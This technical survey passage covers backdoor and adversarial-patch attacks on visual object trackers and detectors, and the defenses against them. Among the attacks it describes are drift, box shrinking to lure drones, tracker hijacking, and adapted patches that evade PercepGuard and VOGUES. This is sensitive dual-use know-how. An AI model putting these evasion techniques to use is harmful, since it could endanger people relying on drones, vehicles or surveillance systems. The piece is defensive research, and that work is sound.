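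The drift could be much faster. With these settings, the largest residual is 1.3 times the drift per frame, so the gate accepts a steady drift of 9 pixels per frame. At that speed the box loses the target in 16 frames.

A narrower gate would help only a little. It uses only the list of boxes, which is the same whether a person starts walking at 3 pixels per frame or stands still while the box drifts away at that speed. To tell the two apart, the defender has to look at the images. Comparing each crop with the previous one doesn't help much, since 3 pixels of drift barely changes a crop 60 pixels wide. Comparing it with a crop from 20 frames earlier is better, because by then the box has moved its full width.

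Forward-backward tracking can also add up small errors. For example, if the box drifts 30 pixels off the target over ten frames, and the backward run accurately follows whatever is now under the box, it ends 30 pixels from the starting point, well outside the gate.

Size can drift as well. A box that shrinks by 2% per frame is half its original width and height after 35 frames. A drone that follows a person keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size, so it flies closer when the box shrinks. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with an umbrella printed with a pattern that shrinks the box, pulling drones close enough to be caught with a net gun. FSBA's boxes shrank in both physical trials, though nobody has tested FSBA on a drone.

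### Evidence from adversarial inputs

Almost all the evidence on these checks comes from adversarial inputs, such as FlyTrap's umbrella, which contain a pattern computed to fool a trained model that has no backdoor. The resulting boxes can look much like those from a backdoored model, and a check that uses only the boxes can't distinguish the two. But a backdoor's trigger is usually more reliable, and an attacker who controls the training can choose how the boxes should move. The figures below are therefore indirect evidence and may overstate how well the checks catch backdoors.

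#### Checks on pictures and outputs

*PAT* (2021) lists AdvIT's detection rate as 97% in a comparison. Xiao and colleagues report that the rate hardly fell when attackers had access to the detector, and that each check took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. Only the fastest checks would keep up with live video at 30 frames per second.

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT only on small pixel changes because, according to its supplement, larger ones would be easy to notice. A printed trigger is a large, visible change. Man and colleagues argue that AdvIT is vulnerable to patches because a patch can stay consistent from frame to frame. If the trigger stays on the target, the shifted earlier frames contain it too, and the model makes the same mistake on them as on the current frame. AdvIT might then flag only the frame in which the trigger first appears.

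Some methods also try to repair the video. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) describes a method that compares a video classifier's outputs on neighboring frames, then reduces the tampering. According to *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), this method rebuilds each tampered frame from clean frames next to it. That could work against a trigger that appears in only one frame, but it can't work in BadTrack's usual setting, where every frame after the first contains the trigger.

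#### PercepGuard and VOGUES

In its own tests, PercepGuard caught up to 99% of adversarial patches that made a detector mistake one class for another, with at most 5% false alarms. The rate fell to 85.6% when attackers also tried to evade PercepGuard. Adding the speed of the car carrying the camera, and the object's speed relative to that car, restored the rate to 99% in simulation. In physical tests with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

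Other teams got weaker results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which a car was mistaken for a pedestrian and reported an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1. A detector that caught 99% of attacks and falsely flagged 5% of clean sequences would score about 0.97 on equal numbers of each.

PercepGuard did far worse when the attack moved boxes only slightly and did not change the class. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That attack targeted laser-based sensing in cars, so the rate may not carry over to cameras. It is still the closest published result to the drift example, and it supports the same conclusion.

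Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) designed *VOGUES* to detect attacks on the track itself. They point out that a hijacked track can look like an ordinary lane change, so a check on motion alone may miss it. VOGUES uses a pose-estimation model to find an object's parts, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and roof. It checks that every tracked box contains a set of parts and that no set of parts lacks a box. A second network checks that the parts move naturally over time. VOGUES caught 99.49% of digital attacks and 93.88% of physical ones, with false-alarm rates of 1.78% in driving and 2.98% in surveillance.

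This could catch slow drift, because the box moves away from the person's limbs. But it works only for objects whose parts the pose model can detect, so it wouldn't protect a tracker following a suitcase or a kite.

#### Tests on single-object trackers

Xie and colleagues' umbrella attack is the most relevant test, because they ran the checks on four single-object trackers, three based on SiamRPN and one on a transformer. They compared a plain version of the attack with one adapted to evade each check. PercepGuard received the last ten boxes and raised an alarm if they didn't look like a pedestrian's. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

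| Check | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Plain attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted attack kept the box in the shape of a standing person and shrank it gradually. To evade VOGUES, Xie and colleagues also designed the umbrella's pattern to fool the object detector and the pose model, so that the false box appeared to contain a person. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but an ordinary umbrella set it off even more often. An operator who tuned VOGUES to tolerate umbrellas would therefore probably miss many of the attacks.

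Evading the checks reduced the attack's success little or not at all. Xie and colleagues' measure of attack success, averaged over the four trackers, was 53.6% for the plain attack, 57.3% for the version that evades PercepGuard and 48.0% for the one that evades VOGUES. They had to rebuild one of VOGUES's networks because its developers had not released it, so the original VOGUES might perform somewhat better.

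They also tested VisionGuard, which monitors the vehicle's own movement for sudden changes. The attack got past it at every threshold they tried, including some that set off alarms during normal tracking. VisionGuard looks for the jerky motion that results when an attack fools a detector on some frames but not others, but a single-object tracker's boxes are naturally smooth even when they are wrong.

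A backdoor should be able to produce the same smooth boxes. Gu and colleagues (2025) already made a tracker's box grow, shrink or follow a chosen path by poisoning the training data. Their attack would not have needed to fool a second model to pass PercepGuard, which checks only the boxes.

Newer checks learn normal consistency instead of using fixed rules. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier on images from three overlapping cameras at two successive time steps. The overlap could expose a trigger that only one camera can see. However, two time steps are a very short window for detecting slow drift. The classifier also learns from examples of attacks, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

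### Missing references and false alarms

#### Triggers that are there from the start

Temporal-consistency checks work best when the tracker behaves normally for a while first. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a case study in which a driving agent built on a language model received seven frames. The first three showed a stop sign, and the attacker then changed it to a speed-limit sign. The agent judged the sudden change implausible and prepared to stop. If all seven frames had shown a speed-limit sign, the agent would have had no change to notice.

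FSBA's trigger can appear in the first frame, in which case an appearance check would use a triggered crop as its reference. The user draws the box in that frame, so it is correct, and a motion gate can at least compare the second box with it. This should catch a box that jumps straight to another object. It would be less useful against a box that shrinks over a second or two, and the gate's filter starts without a reliable velocity estimate.

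A defender who waits for damage before looking for its cause may have to search far back in the video. Attackers can also delay the damage deliberately. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, built text models whose backdoors act only after a set number of triggers.

#### Objects that never get a track

In tracking-by-detection, a backdoored detector can miss an object from the moment it enters the scene. The linker then never starts a track, so motion gating, forward-backward tracking and PercepGuard, which all need an existing track, have no boxes to check. VOGUES could still find a person's limbs without a box around the person, because it looks for limbs with a separate model.

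#### Occlusion and camera cuts

Ordinary events can also break consistency. Suppose a person walks behind a van for 20 frames and, while hidden, moves 1 pixel per frame slower than before. When the person reappears, the true position is 20 pixels from the predicted one, and a 12-pixel gate rejects the correct box.

Kalman filters usually widen the gate the longer they go without an accepted box. An attacker could exploit this with a trigger that first causes a few rejected boxes, then moves the box further in one step than the original gate would have allowed.

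Camera cuts are worse, because everything in the frame changes position at once. A defender can detect the cut and restart the filter, but the first box after the restart becomes the new reference, even if it is wrong. Camera shake is easier to handle, because the defender can measure the background's motion and subtract it.

The umbrella result shows how serious false alarms can be. VOGUES raised an alarm 3.7% of the time in normal tracking. At that rate, a defender checking every frame at 30 frames per second would flag about 67 frames a minute. *PAT* calls a video adversarial only if at least three frames look suspicious, but this helps little when neighboring frames are wrongly flagged together.

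### When the linker keeps the wrong track

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two rules that give tracking-by-detection some built-in protection against short attacks. The linker starts a track only after it has detected an object in H frames, and deletes a track only after R frames without a match. At 30 frames per second, the recommended values are H = 6 and R = 60.

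A few missed detections therefore have no effect. To erase an existing track, an attack has to hide the object for 60 consecutive frames. If it worked on 98% of frames and each frame were independent, it would hide the object for that long only 30% of the time. Backdoors can be more reliable than the adversarial patches of 2019. Zeng and colleagues studied a vanishing attack on YOLOv5 that worked on 99.9% of images before any defense. Under the same assumption, it would hide the object for 60 consecutive frames 94% of the time.

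Jia, Lu and colleagues found a much quicker attack, called tracker hijacking. It hides the object's real bounding box and adds a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the linker to match it with the existing track. This shift makes the Kalman filter estimate a false velocity for the track. By the time the attack stops, the track has moved too far away to match the real object.

The filter from the drift example shows how this works. Take a parked car and a gate of 12 pixels:

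| Attacked frame | Predicted position | False box | Updated position | Updated velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 4.8 |

The attack then ends, and the detector finds the car at position 0 again. But the filter now predicts position 19.2, so the gate rejects the correct box. The false track keeps moving at 4.8 pixels per frame, and after 60 frames without a match it is about 300 pixels away. The tracker needs six detections of the real car before giving it a new track, so the car is untracked for a fifth of a second.

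In this example, the gate makes the attack easier. Without it, the linker would compare the boxes' overlap. If the car's box is 60 pixels wide, a 19-pixel shift still leaves an IoU of about 0.5, which many linkers would accept as a match, so the track would recover.

Jia and colleagues tested tracker hijacking with adversarial patches on 20 driving clips. Hijacking took two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames it worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object worked at most 25% of the time. The hijacking attack needs a false box in a precise position, and a backdoor would have to produce one too. TrojAI's round 13 included detectors with backdoors that shift boxes, but the published tests measure their effect on single images, not on tracks.

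These results suggest that short attacks matter. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes an alarm that counts only attacks lasting longer than R, arguing that the linker absorbs anything shorter. This alarm would miss a three-frame hijack. Lowering R would make a false track disappear sooner, but ordinary missed detections would then break more tracks.

### Trackers that use temporal information

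Separate checks have many gaps, but a tracker that uses more than one frame might resist a backdoor by design. The best evidence is DiMP, the self-updating tracker that BadTrack attacked in 2023. With the trigger in view, the backdoored DiMP scored only about 5 to 6 points below a clean one on five measures.

Huang and colleagues speculate that learning during the video protects a tracker, and they suggest it as a defense. Their test can't confirm this, because DiMP both learns during the video and lacks the division into template and search region that BadTrack exploits. A fairer test would compare two copies of DiMP trained on the same poisoned data, one with this learning switched off at test time.

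Work on adversarial inputs gives some reason to doubt that online updates are enough. In *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024) note that attacks designed for single images do poorly on trackers, which can find the target again after a few frames. They built an attack that carries its changes over from one frame to the next, and it badly reduced the performance of DiMP and RT-MDNet, another tracker that updates itself. They also trained one fixed pattern to add to every frame, which is closer to how a backdoor trigger works.

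Updating could even make recovery harder. A tracker that learns from its own boxes will start to learn the wrong object if its box moves onto it. When the trigger disappears, OSTrack still has its original template, but a tracker that has adapted to another car for two seconds may keep following that car. The effect would depend on how quickly the tracker adapts and whether it permanently keeps the first frame as an example.

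Zhang and colleagues report that TSBA, an attack from March 2026, also works on trackers that use temporal information. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that such trackers resist backdoors by design. DiMP's resistance to BadTrack therefore looks more like a mismatch between one attack and one tracker than a general property of temporal trackers.

Using several frames may still shorten an attack's effects, but an average score over a whole video can hide this. A researcher could test it by showing the trigger to temporal trackers and fixed-template trackers for 10, 30 and 100 frames, removing it, and counting the frames until each tracker returns to its target. No such comparison appears to have been published as of December 2026.

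## Agreement between separate models

A clean tracker should stay on its target when a trigger appears, because nothing in its training taught it to react. A defender can therefore run a second, separately trained tracker on the same video and compare the two boxes. This check, cross-model agreement, works as follows:

1. Give both trackers the same box in the first frame.
2. Let each tracker follow the object with its own search region.
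3. Compute the IoU of the two boxes in every frame.
4. Raise an alarm if the IoU stays below a threshold, such as 0.3, for a set time, such as 15 frames.

Unlike most motion checks, this check needs no period of normal tracking for comparison, and it also catches slow drift. Suppose a backdoored tracker's box drifts sideways by 3 pixels per frame from a target 60 pixels wide. Its IoU with the second tracker's box falls below 0.3 in frame 11, and the check raises an alarm in frame 25. By then the box is 75 pixels off, but the target is still inside the search region.

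### How clean trackers react to the triggers

The best evidence for comparing separate models comes from control tests in the attack papers. When Huang and colleagues added BadTrack's trigger to the LaSOT videos in 2023, a clean OSTrack's success AUC went from 68.11 to 67.48, while a backdoored OSTrack's fell to 17.49. In 2022, Li and colleagues found that a trigger in the first frame lowered a clean SiamFC++ tracker's precision on OTB100 from 84.38 to 80.89, while the tracker backdoored with FSBA scored 25.52. In at least 55% of frames in that second test, the clean tracker's box was within 20 pixels of the target's center and the backdoored tracker's was not.

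Neither team tested agreement as a defense, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such a test on two trackers.

The published averages do set limits on how well the boxes could have agreed. The area under the success curve is, apart from rounding, the tracker's average IoU with the true box. The quantity 1 − IoU also behaves like a distance. If two trackers have average distances a and b from the true box, their average distance d from each other satisfies

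|a − b| ≤ d ≤ a + b

On GOT10K without the trigger, Huang and colleagues' clean and backdoored OSTrack models had average IoUs of 0.853 and 0.860 with the true box. Measuring distance as 1 − IoU, their boxes were on average 0.147 and 0.140 from the true box, so they were at most 0.287 from each other, which means an average IoU of at least 0.71 between the two models. With the trigger, the average IoUs with the true box were 0.844 and 0.355, so the two models' boxes were on average at least 0.49 apart. The table gives the same calculation for all three test sets.

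| Test videos | Average IoU between the two trackers, no trigger | With BadTrack's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GOT10K | at least 0.71 | at most 0.51 |
| LaSOT | at least 0.37 | at most 0.50 |
| LaSOT extension | no useful minimum | at most 0.64 |

On GOT10K's short videos, the trigger must have lowered average agreement. The other two rows are consistent with a drop but can't prove one, because both trackers make so many ordinary errors on those videos. The figures are also averages over whole test sets, while a defender has to decide about one video at a time.

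### Shared training data

The comparisons above assume that the second tracker is clean. This is reasonable for a training-controlled attack like FSBA if the second tracker comes from an unrelated provider. In a poison-only attack, however, both trackers may have been trained on the same poisoned files.

Trackers are often trained on the same public datasets. Huang and colleagues trained SiamRPN++ on COCO, two ImageNet collections and YouTube-BoundingBoxes, and OSTrack on COCO, LaSOT, GOT10K and TrackingNet. Only COCO is common to both, but an attacker who poisoned a popular copy of it would get poisoned data into both training sets. Huang and colleagues chose the frames to poison at random from all the training data, so their results don't show whether poisoning COCO alone would be enough to plant a backdoor.

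With poison throughout the training data, BadTrack corrupts both SiamRPN++ and OSTrack if it leaves the bounding boxes correct, but only SiamRPN++ if it falsifies them. Huang and colleagues attribute OSTrack's resistance to its learning from patches across the whole search region, whereas SiamRPN++ evaluates each candidate region separately. OSTrack's attention also stayed on the object when the trigger appeared.

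The table shows what this would mean for three pairs of trackers on LaSOT, using the same distance rule.

| Pair, both trained on poisoned data | Attacked success AUC | Average IoU between the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| OSTrack and SiamRPN++, correct boxes | 17.49 and 19.51 | anywhere from 0 to 0.98 |
| OSTrack and SiamRPN++, falsified boxes | 67.78 and 7.24 | at most 0.39 |
| OSTrack and DiMP, correct boxes | 17.49 and 49.56 | at most 0.68 |

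DiMP used the same four datasets as OSTrack, so its result shows that a second tracker with a different design can stay mostly free of a backdoor even when it trains on the same poisoned data. But the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and DiMP's resistance may not extend to newer attacks such as TSBA.

A defender can make the two trackers more independent by getting each one's data from a different source. Huang and colleagues note that researchers often download datasets from public mirrors or third parties when the official site is slow or restricted, and they recommend official sources where possible. The trackers also shouldn't share a pretrained backbone, because a backdoor in it could affect both. Training the second tracker to copy the first is even worse, because a classifier's backdoor can survive such copying even when it uses only clean data.

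### Whether two corrupted trackers fail in the same place

If both trackers have the backdoor, the check works only if they make different errors. A targeted attack makes that unlikely. TAT pulls the box onto the trigger, so two trackers with that backdoor would agree almost perfectly on the wrong place. Two trackers trained on poisoned data to follow the same chosen path would also agree.

BadTrack only pushes the box away from the trigger, so where the box lands depends on the scene. If both trackers placed a 60 by 80 box at random in the same 279-pixel search region, the boxes would have an IoU of 0.5 or more only about 1.5% of the time. But OSTrack's errors in Huang and colleagues' examples are far from random. It often settles on a similar object or on the half of the target without the patch, and a second corrupted tracker might well do the same.

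Huang and colleagues give these examples only for OSTrack, so the examples don't show what SiamRPN++ does on the same videos. Comparing the boxes from both backdoored trackers on the triggered LaSOT videos would answer the question for this pair and require no new attack or defense.

### Tests on detectors

The closest published test compares two models that process single images. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object, on 1,000 driving images. They counted a pair of detections as consistent if the boxes had an IoU above a threshold, such as 0.5, and the same label. If the models make N₁ and N₂ detections and M pairs are consistent, the image's score works out as

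C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

A low score raises an alarm. The test used adversarial noise against one of the models, not backdoors. The AUROC was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of models and 0.999 for the best pairs.

Surprisingly, the most similar pairs of models worked best. Noise computed against a Faster R-CNN detector cut its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18, and cut the mAP of a Mask R-CNN segmenter with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. Both models failed, but the false objects they reported differed in number, size and label. Similar models also agreed more closely on clean images, so their agreement dropped more under attack.

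Chen and colleagues then tried to fool both models at once:

| Images | Detector mAP | Segmenter mAP | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Noise against both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Noise against both, also rewarded for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Even in the last case, the AUROC was about 0.95 at the strongest setting tested. This result is encouraging but probably overstates how well the check would work against backdoors. Noise that covers the whole image causes many false detections, which seldom match between two models. But a backdoor that makes an object vanish leaves both corrupted models with no detection at that spot, so their outputs match there.

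The score also covers the whole image. If an image contains ten objects and a backdoored detector misses one while the segmenter finds all ten, C is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. A defender would have to examine each unmatched object separately. A single-object tracker has only one box to compare, so it avoids this problem.

#### Alarms in one direction only

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) does examine unmatched objects. The defense, designed for adversarial patches that hide objects, adds a second model that predicts only where objects are likely to be. It raises an alarm if that model finds a cluster of likely object positions that none of the detector's boxes accounts for. If the detector finds an object that the second model misses, the defense treats this as an ordinary error and keeps the detector's box. This rule lets a fairly weak second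 model check a strong detector, and performance on clean images fell by less than 1%.

Each feature in the second model depends on only a small part of the image, which limits how many features a patch can affect. If the patch is p pixels wide, each feature depends on a region r pixels wide, and neighboring regions start s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features in each direction. For a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel regions and a spacing of 8 pixels, the limit is eight. Xiang and Mittal use this limit to prove that, for some objects, wherever the attacker puts the patch, the system will either detect the object or raise an alarm.

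That reasoning doesn't depend on why the detector misses the object, so it should also apply to a backdoored detector if the second model is clean. Comparing the two models could protect a tracking-by-detection pipeline against attacks that hide objects before they get a track, but it wouldn't catch false objects.

A defender could apply the rule to trackers by raising an alarm only when the second tracker is confident and places the target somewhere other than the first tracker's box. This would avoid many false alarms caused by the second tracker losing a hidden target. However, a trigger that also makes the second tracker less confident could suppress the alarm.

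### Other sensors

A camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, are more independent than two cameras because a printed patch barely changes an object's shape and lidar detectors learn from different data. The survey *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes earlier defenses that compare lidar detections with objects found by stereo cameras or with predicted paths.

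The camera and lidar have to feed separate models for one to check the other. Many cars combine their data in one detector, and *BadFusion* (2024) describes a backdoor for such a detector whose trigger appears only in the camera image. The lidar data can't serve as an independent check there because it feeds the same backdoored model.

### Comparing models before using them

A defender can also look for disagreement before deployment. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, consider a customer who has two independent providers train a model for the same task. The defense searches for a small patch that strongly changes a model's output and makes the two models' internal features differ as much as possible. It measures their similarity with centered kernel alignment,

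CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(‖K₁‖² · ‖K₂‖²)

where K₁ records how similar each pair of images looks to the first model, and K₂ does the same for the second. Because it compares similarities between images, CKA works even if the models have different architectures. A further test, based on how the models respond to fine-tuning, separates real triggers from patterns that would fool a clean model.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1.6% to 11.9% over earlier methods on three types of model, none of which was a tracker. In their setup, the customer supplies clean training data to both providers. If that data contained BadTrack's patches, both models could learn the same backdoor, leaving fewer differences between them for the search to find.

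For trackers, the defender could search for a patch that moves the two trackers' boxes apart. This would give trigger inversion an objective that doesn't require class labels. The defender would still need a way to rule out patterns that fool a clean tracker.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) replaces the second provider with a consumer-protection authority. The authority supplies the training data, knows the training recipe, builds its own pool of models and measures how far the suspect model is from them. A defender without such a pool could train one small reference model on trusted data, as *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) did for classifiers. But a reference tracker trained on little data would often lose the target even without an attack.

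### Agreement inside one detector

Module inconsistency analysis (MIA) needs no second model. Zhang and Liang (2024) designed it in *Towards Robust Object Detection* for two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, in which a proposal network finds regions likely to contain objects and a classification head labels them. If a backdoor affects only the head, the proposal network may still find a person with the trigger while the head labels the region as background.

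For each proposed region, MIA takes the difference between the two scores,

sᵢ = |rᵢ − pᵢ|

where rᵢ is the proposal network's score and pᵢ the head's. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.10, the difference is 0.85. MIA drops negligible differences, averages the rest and flags the detector if the average exceeds a threshold, which Zhang and Liang set at 0.58. They tested it on four detectors with a backdoor that makes objects vanish, using a white patch as the trigger and poisoning 5% of the training data.

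| Detector | Average difference, clean | Average difference, backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The threshold separates all the averages, but by only 0.03 in two cases. Zhang and Liang trained each version from five random starts and don't report how much the results varied, so some individual models may have fallen on the wrong side of the threshold. A bigger problem for a defender is that the published procedure runs on images that contain the trigger. Scene-level attacks defeat MIA by corrupting both parts of the detector.

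Zhang and Liang repair a flagged detector by resetting the weights of its most inconsistent part to random values, then fine-tuning the whole detector on clean images with color changes and flips. For Faster R-CNN, this raised mAP on triggered images from 8.8 to 28.5, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 14.9. In a separate test on the FPN version, resetting and fine-tuning reached 26.2 without the image changes and 29.1 with them. Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the reset.

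The repair lowered clean mAP by 5.2 to 7.6 points from the backdoored detectors' original scores. Zhang and Liang's summary puts the loss on clean images below 4%, but the loss is small only in comparison with detectors that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning.

Each of the four repaired detectors has identical scores on clean and triggered images, to three decimal places, on all six measures. Even a detector with no backdoor should change a few predictions when a patch covers part of every object, so one set of scores may be a copy of the other.

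### Costs and false alarms

Running a second tracker of similar size doubles the computation, but TRACE requires far more, with 80 extra passes per frame. The defender could reduce the computation further by running the second tracker on every fifth frame. A target that moves 5 pixels per frame shifts by 25 pixels between those frames, well within the search region's reach of about 140 pixels. Chen and colleagues' pair of models processed 20 images per second, which is too slow to check every frame of ordinary video.

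Ordinary disagreement between clean models is harder to deal with. On LaSOT, clean OSTrack and SiamRPN++ models have average IoUs of about 0.68 and 0.48 with the true box. By the distance rule, the average IoU between their boxes can't exceed 0.80 and could be much lower. Pairing OSTrack with a weaker tracker to gain independence therefore causes more false alarms.

A single error can also make the trackers disagree for a long time. If a person walks behind a van and one tracker switches to a passer-by, each tracker will keep searching around its own box, and the alarm may continue long after the person reappears. The defender could restart the second tracker from the first one's box, but if the first one made the error, both will then follow the wrong person. Giving both trackers the same search region would keep them closer together, but once a backdoored tracker had moved that region away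 from the target, the clean tracker couldn't find the target either.

An alarm doesn't show which tracker is right. An operator can stop the drone or ask a person to check, but an attacker could then use the trigger just to interrupt tracking. A third tracker would allow a majority vote. If each of the three had an independent 5% chance of carrying the attacker's backdoor, at least two would carry it 0.7% of the time. If they instead shared a training dataset that had a 5% chance of giving them all the backdoor, that figure would be 5%, and the attacker would win the vote whenever the corrupted trackers agreed.
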